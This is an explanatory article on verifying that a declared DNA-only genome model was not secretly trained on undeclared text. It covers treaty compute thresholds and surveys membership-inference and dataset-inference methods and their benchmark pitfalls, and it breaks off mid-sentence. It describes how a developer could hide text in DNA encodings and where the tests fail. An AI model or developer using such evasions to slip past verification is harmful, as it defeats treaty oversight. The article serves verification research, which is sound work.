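# Testing whether a narrow AI model was trained on undeclared text

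## The inspector's question and the terms it needs

A genome language model is a neural network that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. Biologists use such models to estimate which mutations are harmful and to design new sequences. The same sort of network, trained on English or computer code instead of DNA, becomes a general language model like those behind chatbots. The two differ mostly in their training data, which an outsider cannot read directly from the finished model.

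Suppose a developer declares that its model has 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and that it trained the model only on 300 billion letters of DNA. An inspector receives the finished model and suspects that the developer also used web pages, books or code. Even an inconspicuous one per cent of those 300 billion letters would hold roughly five thousand books of English text. The developer could also have trained on the text separately from the DNA. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data.

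A *declared narrow model* is a model whose developer states that they trained it only on data from one named domain. *Undeclared text* is natural language or code that the developer used in training but did not declare.

### Why the question arises

The question comes from proposals to halt or cap the training of the most capable AI systems. These proposals mostly measure training by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and must specify which training may continue. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between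 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Developers don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per letter, so the DNA model above took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just inside the monitored range.

The draft does not exempt narrow models as a class. Its summary mentions letting people build safe narrow models, and Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, so long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. But Article VIII governs research, and the training thresholds in Article IV apply whatever the data. Under Article IV, the agreement's technical body may grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director deems safe, though either the United States or China can veto them. A carve-out can allow a training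 run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council for a carve-out, and its Article VIII lacks the permission for application-specific research.

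So if a DNA model gets favourable treatment, it is because somebody judged the activity safe. That judgement presumably rests on the developer's declaration that the data is DNA, which gives a developer who wants a general model a reason to falsely declare a narrow one.

Other proposals also rely on compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a compute threshold with mandatory audits above it, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency set legally binding limits on computation. Rules about the data itself are rarer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives one example, a requirement that training runs use specific types of data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include the goal of checking that declared data has the required properties. In *Mechanisms to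 Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider requiring countries to filter dangerous information out of training data, which they rate as moderately easy to do and harder to verify. They also argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet.

Under the 2025 draft, the developer must report all training code and data before a monitored run starts, and the technical body's staff get supervised access to the data. On request, the developer also hands over checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and the final model. An inspector can look through the declared data and confirm that it is DNA. But as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a clean dataset proves little on its own, because the developer may have trained on a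 different one.

### Tokens, loss and training

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, units drawn from a fixed vocabulary. In a general model, a token is typically a word or part of a word. In a DNA model, it may be a single letter (A, C, G or T). A vocabulary with only those four entries cannot represent an English sentence directly, but checking the vocabulary only partly answers the inspector's question. Some models use a vocabulary of bytes, which can represent any file. A developer who means to cheat can also encode text in the four DNA letters, because a string of four letters has 256 possible combinations, one for every possible byte.

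At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *loss* on a text is the average surprise at the tokens that actually came, meaning the mean negative log-probability. For a text x of n tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. A model with no information about DNA, which always gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4, also has a loss of 2 bits.

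Training lowers this number. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats with the next batch. One full pass over the data is an *epoch*. A text in the training data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*. Training lowers the loss on members directly, and on non-members only to the extent that they resemble members. A member therefore tends to have a somewhat lower loss than a similar non-member, and this gap tends to be larger if the developer ran many epochs. Most tests on individual texts depend on the gap, which can be very small.

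How well a tester can look for undeclared training text depends on their access to the model. With *black-box* access, the tester can submit inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds the token probabilities, from which the tester can calculate the loss. *White-box* access adds the weights, so the tester can also examine the network's internal computations or continue training it.

The inspector in the 2025 draft has white-box access, the declared data and the training code. Most published studies assume less, often much less, because they deal with an outsider testing a company that discloses little. The extra material lets the inspector build a *reference model*, which is a model that the tester trains on known data to learn how a model behaves with or without a given text. Here, the inspector could repeat the declared recipe on the declared DNA. Scher and colleagues calculate that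 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. On the same assumptions, our hypothetical DNA model would take a little over nine days to retrain. Retraining is a realistic request near the lower threshold but an expensive one near the upper. It would probably have to happen on site, since the draft forbids inspectors to take data out of the training facility.

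### Two error rates and a summary score

A test that looks at single texts gives each one a score and flags those above some cutoff as members. To find out how good it is, a researcher runs it on texts whose status is already known. Suppose there are 100 members and 100 non-members, with these results:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Non-members | 5 | 95 | 100 |

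The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Of the 65 flagged texts, 60 are members, but that share is so high only because the researcher made half of the texts members.

If an inspector runs the same test on 10,000 web pages, 100 of which the developer used, she can expect 60 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about one flag in nine is right. If the developer is honest and used none of the pages, she will still get about 500 flags. The difference between 555 and 500 might be enough to tell cheating from honesty if she knew that the false positive rate was exactly 5%, but at a rate of 5.5%, an honest developer would produce 550 flags.

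This is central to a criticism by Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Convincing evidence requires a demonstrably low false positive rate, and measuring that rate means observing how the test behaves when the developer did not use the text. They consider this impossible for a large general model, because outsiders do not know its exact training set and cannot feasibly retrain it. Both obstacles are somewhat weaker for a declared narrow model. The declaration is a precise hypothesis about the training set, and near the 10^22 threshold the inspector could train one or more models on exactly the declared data, so the hypothesis is known to be true of them.

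A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms but also catches fewer members. To compare tests without choosing a cutoff, researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.6 means that the member scores higher in 6,000 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

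An inspector who means to accuse somebody should ask for a test's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The AUC is a poor guide to how useful a test would be in an accusation, because quite different tests can have the same AUC. For example, two tests could both have an AUC of 0.6. In the first, 20 of the 100 members score above every non-member and the other 80 look just like non-members, so the inspector can catch a fifth of the members with no false alarms. In the second, every member's score is slightly higher than it otherwise would be, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. This test catches two or three members in 100 at a false positive rate of 1%.

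The error rates above apply to single texts. For a verdict on the whole model, the equivalent of the true positive rate is *power*, the chance that a test detects undeclared text of a given kind and amount when the model was trained on it. A power figure has to state both the kind and the amount, because a test could have high power against 3 billion characters of English prose and almost none against 30 million characters of Python.

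### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether a model "saw" web text may mean any of three things:

- Did the developer train on this particular text, say one Wikipedia article?
- Did the developer train on this collection, say the whole of English Wikipedia?
- Did the developer train on any text of this kind, say any English prose at all?

The inspector needs to answer the question about kind. Convincing evidence that the model was trained on one English article, or on Wikipedia, is enough, because the developer declared only DNA. Ruling out Wikipedia settles very little, because the developer may have used news sites, novels or a private archive that the inspector has never heard of, and she can only test for texts and collections she already has.

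In the question about kind, "any" is too strict, because DNA databases contain some English. The common FASTA file format gives each sequence a header line, usually with an identifier and often with a species name and a short description. A developer who did not strip out the headers trained the model on all of them. The inspector therefore wants to know whether the training included more natural language or code than the declared data accounts for. She has the declared data, so she can count how much it accounts for, which an outside researcher usually cannot do.

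Several types of tests are relevant to these questions. *Membership inference* estimates from a model's behaviour whether one particular text was in its training data. *Dataset inference* combines many weak membership scores into a statistical test of whether a whole collection was used. *Extraction* is an attempt to make the model reproduce a training text, word for word or nearly so. Tests for a kind of text check whether the model handles English or code better than training on the declared data could explain. Other methods need preparation before or during the training run, such as planting recognisable strings in the data or keeping verifiable training records. Only the tests for a kind of text directly address the inspector's question. The other methods can help her answer yes, but they give much weaker support for answering no.

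### An open problem since 2024

A 2024 survey by Reuel and colleagues lists as an open question how to verify that a developer did, or did not, train a model on a given dataset. It treats the negative half as something future research could take up, and it asks only about a given dataset, which is easier than asking about every English text in existence. The best-developed approach it cites comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), which defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data used to produce a set of weights, including what kind of data it was. Reuel and colleagues note that the protocol may miss small additions of harmful data and that it requires the trainer to disclose data, weights and code to the verifier. This disclosure is an obstacle between commercial rivals, but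 less of one under a treaty that already requires it.

Work since then has mostly gone into cryptographic evidence that the developer produces. *ZKPROV* (2025) offers a zero-knowledge proof that a developer trained a model on a specific authenticated dataset. Such a proof convinces a verifier of a claim without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of the training process itself as only beginning to reach formal definitions and prototypes. In these proofs, the developer first commits to a dataset, and the proof then ties the model to that commitment. This assumes that the developer committed to the dataset honestly, which an inspector cannot take for granted. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes the case of a developer who chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes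 the assumption as consistent with the existing literature. If the contents stay secret, a developer could commit to DNA and web text together, call it DNA, and still produce a valid proof.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) comes closest to an answer. In its method, the trainer builds a tamper-evident record during training. A verifier who also has the training data can query that record to check that a given sample was not used. With only the final model, the method covers false claims that a sample was included, but not false claims that one was excluded. An inspector under the 2025 draft would have the data, so the method might work for her if the developer kept such a record from the first step of training. If the developer supplies the weights, a dataset and a declaration but no such record, the problem from the 2024 survey is still open.

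## How a single text is scored for membership

An inspector without a training record has to rely on the model's behaviour. She picks a text she suspects the model was trained on, such as an encyclopedia article about lighthouses, runs it through the model, and records the probability the model gave each token. A membership score combines these probabilities into one number. Most of these scores come from privacy research, where they are called attacks because a successful test exposes somebody's data.

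If the model's vocabulary is the four DNA letters, the inspector must first guess how a cheating developer would have encoded text in them. If the guess is wrong, every score described below is meaningless.

### Plain loss

The simplest score is the loss L(x). *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018) defines membership testing as a game. A referee draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it, and tosses a coin. On heads, the referee gives the tester a random item from the training set, and on tails, a fresh item from the population. The tester, who can query the model, guesses whether the item came from the training set. The *advantage* of a method is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so blind guessing has an advantage of 0.

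Their tester answers "non-member" with probability L(x)/B, where L(x) is the model's loss on the text x and B is the largest possible loss. If the average loss is 0.2B on training items and 0.3B on fresh ones, the tester wrongly rejects 20% of members and correctly rejects 30% of non-members. Its advantage is the difference between these two rates, 0.1. In general, the advantage is the difference between the two average losses, divided by B. Later papers mostly replace the random answer with a fixed cutoff τ and call x a member if L(x) < τ.

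A single cutoff treats all texts as equally difficult. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tests this method on an image classifier trained on half of a collection of 50,000 pictures. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the method is most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Of the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. Some pictures are easy for a classifier whether or not it trained on them. The same is true of texts, since any competent model of English will predict most of a list of the numbers from 1 to 100.

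If language models follow the same pattern, a high loss on the lighthouse article is stronger evidence that the model wasn't trained on it than a low loss is that it was.

### Comparing the loss with a yardstick

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports this problem in a search for memorised text among samples generated by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Many of the samples with the lowest loss were uninteresting. Some were very common text, and others repeated one phrase over and over, which language models tend to give high probabilities even when they have never seen the passage. The paper's remedy is to compare the loss with a second measure of how predictable the text is, to check whether the loss is low for that particular text.

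One such measure is the size of the text after compression. The program zlib shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. If Z(x) is the compressed size in bits, the score is

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)},$$

and a low value suggests membership. Suppose that a news paragraph and an endlessly repeated phrase are both 256 tokens long, and both have a loss of 1 bit per token. The paragraph compresses to 4,400 bits and the repeated phrase to 250. The paragraph's score is about eighteen times lower, which makes it the suspect, although plain loss could not tell the two apart. All the samples in the 2020 paper were 256 tokens long. When lengths vary, a tester should multiply L(x) by the number of tokens so that she compares a total with a total.

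Compression corrects for repetition inside a text. It does much less for a famous text, such as a proverb or a standard software licence, which may contain little repetition but turns up all over the web. For that, the tester needs a second language model R:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = \frac{L_M(x)}{L_R(x)}.$$

If text A has a loss of 2.0 under the suspect model M and 2.1 under the reference model R, its score is 2.0/2.1, or about 0.95. If text B has losses of 3.0 and 4.0, its score is 0.75. B is the stronger candidate for membership despite its higher loss, because M predicts it much better than R does. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used two smaller versions of GPT-2 as R, on the conjecture that a small model trained on the same data memorises fewer rare texts. It suggests a model trained on entirely different data as an alternative.

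What the ratio measures depends on the choice of R. Suppose the inspector retrains the declared recipe on the declared DNA and uses the result as R. R will predict all English badly, so if the developer used a substantial amount of English, the ratio will be low for practically every English text, including articles written last week. That would be strong evidence of training on English, but not of training on the lighthouse article in particular. To test for the article itself, she needs an R that has learned English without it. A published general model would be a poor choice because it has probably trained on the same encyclopedia, and its own low loss on the article would hide the signal. Published models also tend to have different vocabularies, in which case she has to compare total bits for the whole text instead of bits per token.

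The checkpoints that the 2025 draft agreement lets her request could also serve as references. If the loss on the article drops much more between two checkpoints than the loss on similar articles, the developer may have trained on the article between them. This test fails if the developer trained on text first and hands over only checkpoints from the DNA stage.

Some scoring methods do not need a second model. The 2020 paper also compares the loss on a text with the loss on a lowercased copy, because a model that has memorised a passage assigns a higher probability to its original capitalisation. A related method compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions.

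### Scoring the hardest tokens

Averaging over all tokens can let a run of easy words hide one very improbable word. Take a five-token sentence with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Please | close | the | front | aquarium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/64 |
| Surprise (bits) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The surprises add up to 12 bits, so the loss is 12/5 = 2.4 bits per token. A second sentence with surprises of 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 bits has the same loss, but none of its surprises is far from the average.

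*Min-K%*, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, rests on the assumption that non-members tend to contain a few such outliers, whereas training has raised the probability of the outliers in members. It keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probability. In the notation of Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, with I_k(x) for the positions of those tokens,

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|I_k(x)|}\sum_{i \in I_k(x)} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

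Here a *higher* score (closer to zero) suggests membership. With k = 40, the tester keeps two of the five tokens. In the first sentence, these are "aquarium" and "Please", which give a score of (−6 − 3)/2 = −4.5. The second sentence scores (−3 − 3)/2 = −3, so Min-K% ranks it as more likely to be a member.

A low probability can have two causes, however. The model may have strongly expected something else, or there may have been many reasonable continuations. *Min-K%++* tries to separate the two by comparing the actual token with all the tokens that could have stood in its place:

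$$z_i = \frac{\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the next token's log-probability when that token is sampled from the model's own distribution. The score is the average of the lowest k% of the z_i values.

Suppose the model gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then μ is −1.75 and σ is about 0.83, so a token with probability 1/8 gets z = (−3 + 1.75)/0.83, or about −1.5. At another position, the model gives 1/8 to each of four tokens and 1/16 to each of eight others. There μ is −3.5 and σ is 0.5, and 1/8 is the highest probability any token has, so a token with that probability gets z = +1.

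The correction works better for large vocabularies than for small ones. If a DNA model gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4, σ is zero and z is undefined. If the probabilities are nearly equal, dividing by σ inflates tiny differences. This would matter to an inspector who tests for English encoded in DNA letters.

Two scores from 2026 adjust the same idea. Kwak and Kim replace the mean μ_i with the log-probability of the model's most likely token, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They then average over neighbouring tokens, because memorised passages span whole phrases. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract from each token's surprise a multiple λ of the *entropy*, which is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that position. A surprise of 2 bits is therefore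 stronger evidence of membership where the entropy is 5 bits than where it is 2. The entropy equals −μ_i, so with λ = 1 their term is the numerator of z_i with its sign reversed. They also count only the first occurrence of each token, since a token is easier to predict once it has appeared in the text.

All of these scores use the model under test to estimate a text's difficulty, so they cannot fully separate a non-member that the model predicts well from a member it has learned. If the developer trained the model on thousands of other articles about the sea, the model may predict the one about lighthouses well even if it was not in the training data.

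### The likelihood ratio attack

The most direct way to find out how difficult a text is for a model that has not trained on it is to train such models. Carlini and colleagues built the *likelihood ratio attack*, or LiRA, on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The tester assembles a pool of texts that includes x, and trains many reference models on random halves of the pool, imitating the recipe of the model under test.
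2. She measures the loss on x in each reference model and sorts the results into two groups, IN for the models that trained on x and OUT for the rest.
3. She fits a bell curve to each group, which takes two means and two standard deviations.
4. She measures the loss on x in the model under test and divides the height of the IN curve at that point by the height of the OUT curve.

In symbols, with N(· | μ, σ²) for the height of a bell curve,

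$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{N\big(L(x)\mid \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{N\big(L(x)\mid \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}.$$

A value above 1 favours membership. The ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem that no other test with the same false positive rate identifies more members. This guarantee holds only if the two curves are accurate. Carlini and colleagues found that their image classifiers' losses did not follow bell curves, so they used log(p/(1 − p)) instead, where p is the probability of the correct label. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared the plain loss with the model's raw output scores and kept the loss because it separated members from non-members better. The same set of reference models can be used to test every text in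 the pool, because each text is in the training data of about half of them.

Suppose the loss on the lighthouse article averages 2.9 in the IN models and 3.0 in the OUT models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, and the model under test has a loss of 2.92. That is 0.2 standard deviations above the IN mean and 0.8 below the OUT mean. The height of a bell curve at d standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so

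$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.2^2/2}}{e^{-0.8^2/2}} = \frac{0.980}{0.726} \approx 1.35.$$

To turn the ratio of 1.35 into a probability, the inspector multiplies her prior odds by it. If she thought there was an even chance of membership, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.35:1, and the probability from 50% to about 57%. If she thought the developer had used one such article in a hundred, the probability rises from 1% to about 1.35%.

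With these curves, the loss would have to be as low as 2.65 for the ratio to reach 20, which would be strong evidence. Only about 6 members in 1,000 and about 2 non-members in 10,000 have a loss that low. These invented curves are also fairly favorable to the tester. If every text had a gap of one standard deviation, the AUC would be 0.76, whereas Hayes and colleagues got AUCs below 0.7 on language models trained under typical conditions.

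The width of the gap depends on how closely the model has fitted its training data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's success because they tested it on models that were overconfident on their training examples. They also find that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on fresh data to its loss on training data. An inspector can compute this ratio for the declared DNA before she trains anything, if she has comparable DNA that the developer did not use. The ratio may not apply to the undeclared text, which could have gone through more or fewer epochs than the DNA.

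#### Leaving out the IN models

The *offline* version of LiRA uses only OUT models and calculates how often a model that did not train on x would have a loss this low. In the example, about 21% of such models would have a loss at least 0.8 standard deviations below the OUT mean, so the result is little evidence that the model trained on x. Because the tester trains the OUT models without x, she can reuse them for any text she thinks of later.

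For a declared narrow model, the offline version also avoids an error that the full LiRA can make. Suppose the inspector trains her OUT models on exactly the declared DNA, and her IN models on the DNA plus the lighthouse article, but the developer secretly used a million English web pages that did not include the article. The developer's model will then have a far lower loss on the article than either group. With curves of equal width, the ratio grows without limit as the loss falls, so the full LiRA would wrongly classify the article as a member with great confidence, because neither of its two hypotheses is true. The offline version supports only the claim the inspector needs, that a model trained on the declared data would be very unlikely to predict this article so well. She still has to rule out innocent causes, such as a retraining recipe that differs from the original.

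The obstacle is the compute needed to train the reference models. Hayes and colleagues used 128 of them for the full version and 64 for the offline one. Training 64 models the size of the hypothetical DNA model would take 16 H100 chips about a year and seven months. The inspector could train fewer or smaller models, but using few gives a poor estimate of the curve, and using small ones puts its centre in the wrong place.

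A rival method, the *robust membership inference attack* (RMIA), partly addresses the second problem. It divides the probability that the model under test gives to x by the average probability from the reference models, then calculates the same ratio for a large set of comparison texts. The score is the share of comparison texts whose ratios are below x's by at least a margin that the tester sets. If the model under test is better than the reference models at predicting everything, all the ratios rise together and the ranking stays much the same. In one offline comparison by Hayes and colleagues, on models with 10 million weights, RMIA did better than LiRA. But with 10,000 comparison texts, RMIA cannot resolve false positive rates below about one in 10,000.

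#### Keeping the tokens apart

Both methods usually reduce a text to one number first. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that this discards evidence, because the losses on a text's tokens vary together across reference models.

Suppose a text has two tokens whose losses each have a standard deviation of 0.1 across reference models, with a correlation of 0.9, and training on the text lowers the first token's loss by 0.1 but leaves the second unchanged. The average loss then falls by 0.05, about half of its standard deviation. The difference between the losses falls by 0.1, more than two of its standard deviations, because most of the shared variation cancels. Rossi and colleagues therefore fit a single bell curve with one dimension per token, including the correlations between tokens. For 128 tokens, there are 8,256 separate variances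 and covariances to estimate, so they use a statistical method that works with few reference models, and pool the IN and OUT models to estimate one set of correlations.

### What access to the weights adds

Every score so far needs only grey-box access. An inspector with the weights can also compute *gradients*. The gradient of the loss on a text gives, for every weight, the direction and strength of the push from one training step on that text. The model gives each candidate token v a raw score, which it then converts into a probability p(v). The gradient for that raw score is p(v) − 1 if v is the token that actually came next, and p(v) otherwise. If the model predicts the text perfectly, these gradients are all zero and training on the text would change nothing. The gradients for weights deeper in the network combine these errors with the network's internal activations, so two texts with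 the same loss can have quite different gradients.

No simple formula identifies members from those patterns, so researchers train a second program, a classifier, to do it. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) does this for pretrained language models. SAFR AI, the lab behind that paper, reports very strong results from using gradients together with a random sample of less than 0.001% of the training data, in a summary titled *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*.

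That small sample is a problem for the inspector because her known members, though plentiful, are all DNA, and the developer denies that there are any others. A classifier that has learned how the gradients of familiar DNA differ from those of unfamiliar DNA may fail on English. She could instead train reference models on DNA mixed with known English and use them to train the classifier, but this would take more training runs, and the patterns might not carry over to the suspect model.

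Researchers have also built membership tests on a model's internal activations, including its hidden states (the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer) and its attention patterns, which record how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Tan, Liu and colleagues (*When Routing Reveals Membership*, October 2026) use a by-product of these activations, the routing probabilities in a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each text, they average the probability that the router gave to each expert in each layer. They give these averages to a classifier along with the usual scores based on token probabilities, and train it on reference models whose training texts they know.

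The routing averages raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across nine combinations of model and text source. The gain persisted when the router's weights stayed fixed during training, so it does not depend on the router memorising anything. Training changes the hidden states, and the router's choices reflect part of that change.

Their tester saw token probabilities and routing records but not the weights. An inspector who has the weights can generate the routing records herself and read the hidden states. However, all their results concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing general model further on a smaller dataset. They do not show that routing records would reveal one web page in the training data of a model trained from scratch on billions of letters of DNA.

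### Models that do not read from left to right

A *masked* model is trained to predict hidden tokens in a sequence from the tokens on both sides. Several widely used protein models, including Meta's ESM-2, work this way. The loss formula does not apply to them directly, because it conditions each token only on the earlier ones.

A tester can hide one token at a time and average the surprise at each:

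$$\tilde{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i \mid \text{all other tokens of } x).$$

This takes n runs of the model for a text of n tokens, which is practical for single articles. Plain loss, the reference ratio, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and LiRA all have direct counterparts that use these probabilities. LiRA is the easiest to adapt, because it requires only a number that the tester can measure the same way on every model. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a sequence, that number could be the training error.

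Some other scores mean less for a masked model. Its masked surprises do not add up to the surprise at the whole text, because each token is predicted from neighbours that it also helps to predict. The zlib score therefore no longer compares two measures of the same thing, though the tester can still use it to rank texts. Ke and colleagues' rule of counting only first occurrences also stops working, because a masked model can use the later copies to predict the first.

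The membership signal may also be weaker in a masked model. During training, the model typically predicts only a fraction of the tokens in each pass, and the tester does not know which. After one epoch, many tokens of a member text will have served only as context. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Hayes and colleagues mention one earlier study of small masked language models, but note that it used only one reference model, which makes the scores harder to calibrate.

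## Controlled experiments on single-text tests

To measure how often a membership score is right, a researcher needs a model with published training data, some texts from that data, and some texts that could have been in it but were not. The non-members are the hardest part to get right, because if they differ from the members in date, topic or style, a score can separate the two groups by that difference alone.

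### Old pages against new pages

Early benchmarks for language models used dates to find non-members. WikiMIA, released with Min-K%, takes Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members, because a model finished before 2023 can't have trained on the later pages. Later benchmarks did the same with Stack Exchange posts and patents. Researchers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on sets like these. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) count more than ten new methods within a few months, most of them evaluated on data collected after the fact.

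New pages mention new things, so a reader can tell that an article about the 2024 Olympics is a non-member without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrates this with "blind" classifiers, which read the texts but never query the model. They matched or beat the published membership tests on the tests' own benchmarks. On some of these datasets, a classifier that only counts words separates members from non-members almost perfectly. A high AUC on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a score can detect training.

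Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the dates contribute. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The members were Wikipedia articles from before March 2020. The non-members came either from the same period or from August 2023 onwards. For the model with 12 billion weights, the AUCs were:

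| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and the members' source are the same in both columns, so nearly all of the apparent success comes from the choice of non-members. Duan and colleagues also measured the share of seven-word sequences in each non-member that occur in the training data. The average was over 30% for articles from the same period and about 14% for the later ones.

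An inspector could easily repeat this mistake. If she needs English texts that the developer cannot have used, she will naturally turn to articles written after the model was finished. Before she compares their scores with those of older articles, she should train a blind classifier on the two groups. If it can tell them apart, a difference in the model's scores does not show that the model was trained on the older articles. Reference models avoid part of this problem because she can compare different models' losses on the same text.

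### Near-chance results on Pythia

The Pile has a test portion that Pythia never trained on. Duan and colleagues used it to get non-members from the same sources and years as the members. They tested five scores on seven kinds of text and on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights: plain loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, a comparison with a reference model, and a comparison with slightly altered copies of the text.

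No score reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. On general web pages, plain loss had an AUC of 0.516 and the reference comparison had an AUC of 0.582 for the 12-billion-parameter model. On GitHub, the zlib ratio did best, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.72 depending on model size.

The reference comparison was usually the best of the five, but only with a well-chosen reference. Duan and colleagues tried several published models as references, and most worked poorly. An inspector who can train her own references has an advantage here.

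Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the poor results. One is that the models saw a very large amount of data, nearly all of it about once. To check this, they tested copies of the models saved at different points in training, using texts from the latest 100 training steps as members. The AUC began near 0.5, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then declined as the model saw more data. Because the members were always recent, forgetting can't explain the decline. They also tested a separate family of models that had made different numbers of passes over subsets of web text. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes.

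The other explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data, sharing many phrases with it even after careful removal of duplicates. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in non-member biomedical papers also occurred in the training data, compared with 77% for GitHub. When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers and from 0.678 to 0.878 on GitHub. They do not recommend this filter for benchmarks, because selecting the non-members least like the training data introduces a new distribution shift. Overlap alone also can't explain the differences between kinds of text, since GitHub had the most overlap and was still the easiest to classify.

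A false alarm caused by overlap with other undeclared English texts is harmless for the inspector's purposes, because she would still be right that the developer used undeclared English.

Small differences in wording can cause the opposite error. Duan and colleagues took members from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. A plain-loss cutoff that flagged 10% of genuine non-members flagged only 2.5% of these altered members. The altered members looked less like training data than papers the model had never seen, probably because the substituted words were slightly odd in context. The inspector may therefore miss an article if her copy has been edited since the developer downloaded it, or if the developer paraphrased the text before training.

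### LiRA with thousands of reference models

All five scores in the Pythia study take little compute, so a better test might have succeeded. To find out, Hayes and colleagues ran the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, at a much larger scale than anyone before them. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on English web pages from the public C4 collection. LiRA trains each model on a random half of a pool of texts, so the test could not identify members by their dates or topics.

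In most experiments they used 128 reference models, about 64 of which had trained on any given text. More would hardly have helped: going from 128 to 256 models trained on the text improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Their main experiment used a common rule for spending a fixed compute budget well, which is to train on 20 tokens per weight and to see each text once. The results were:

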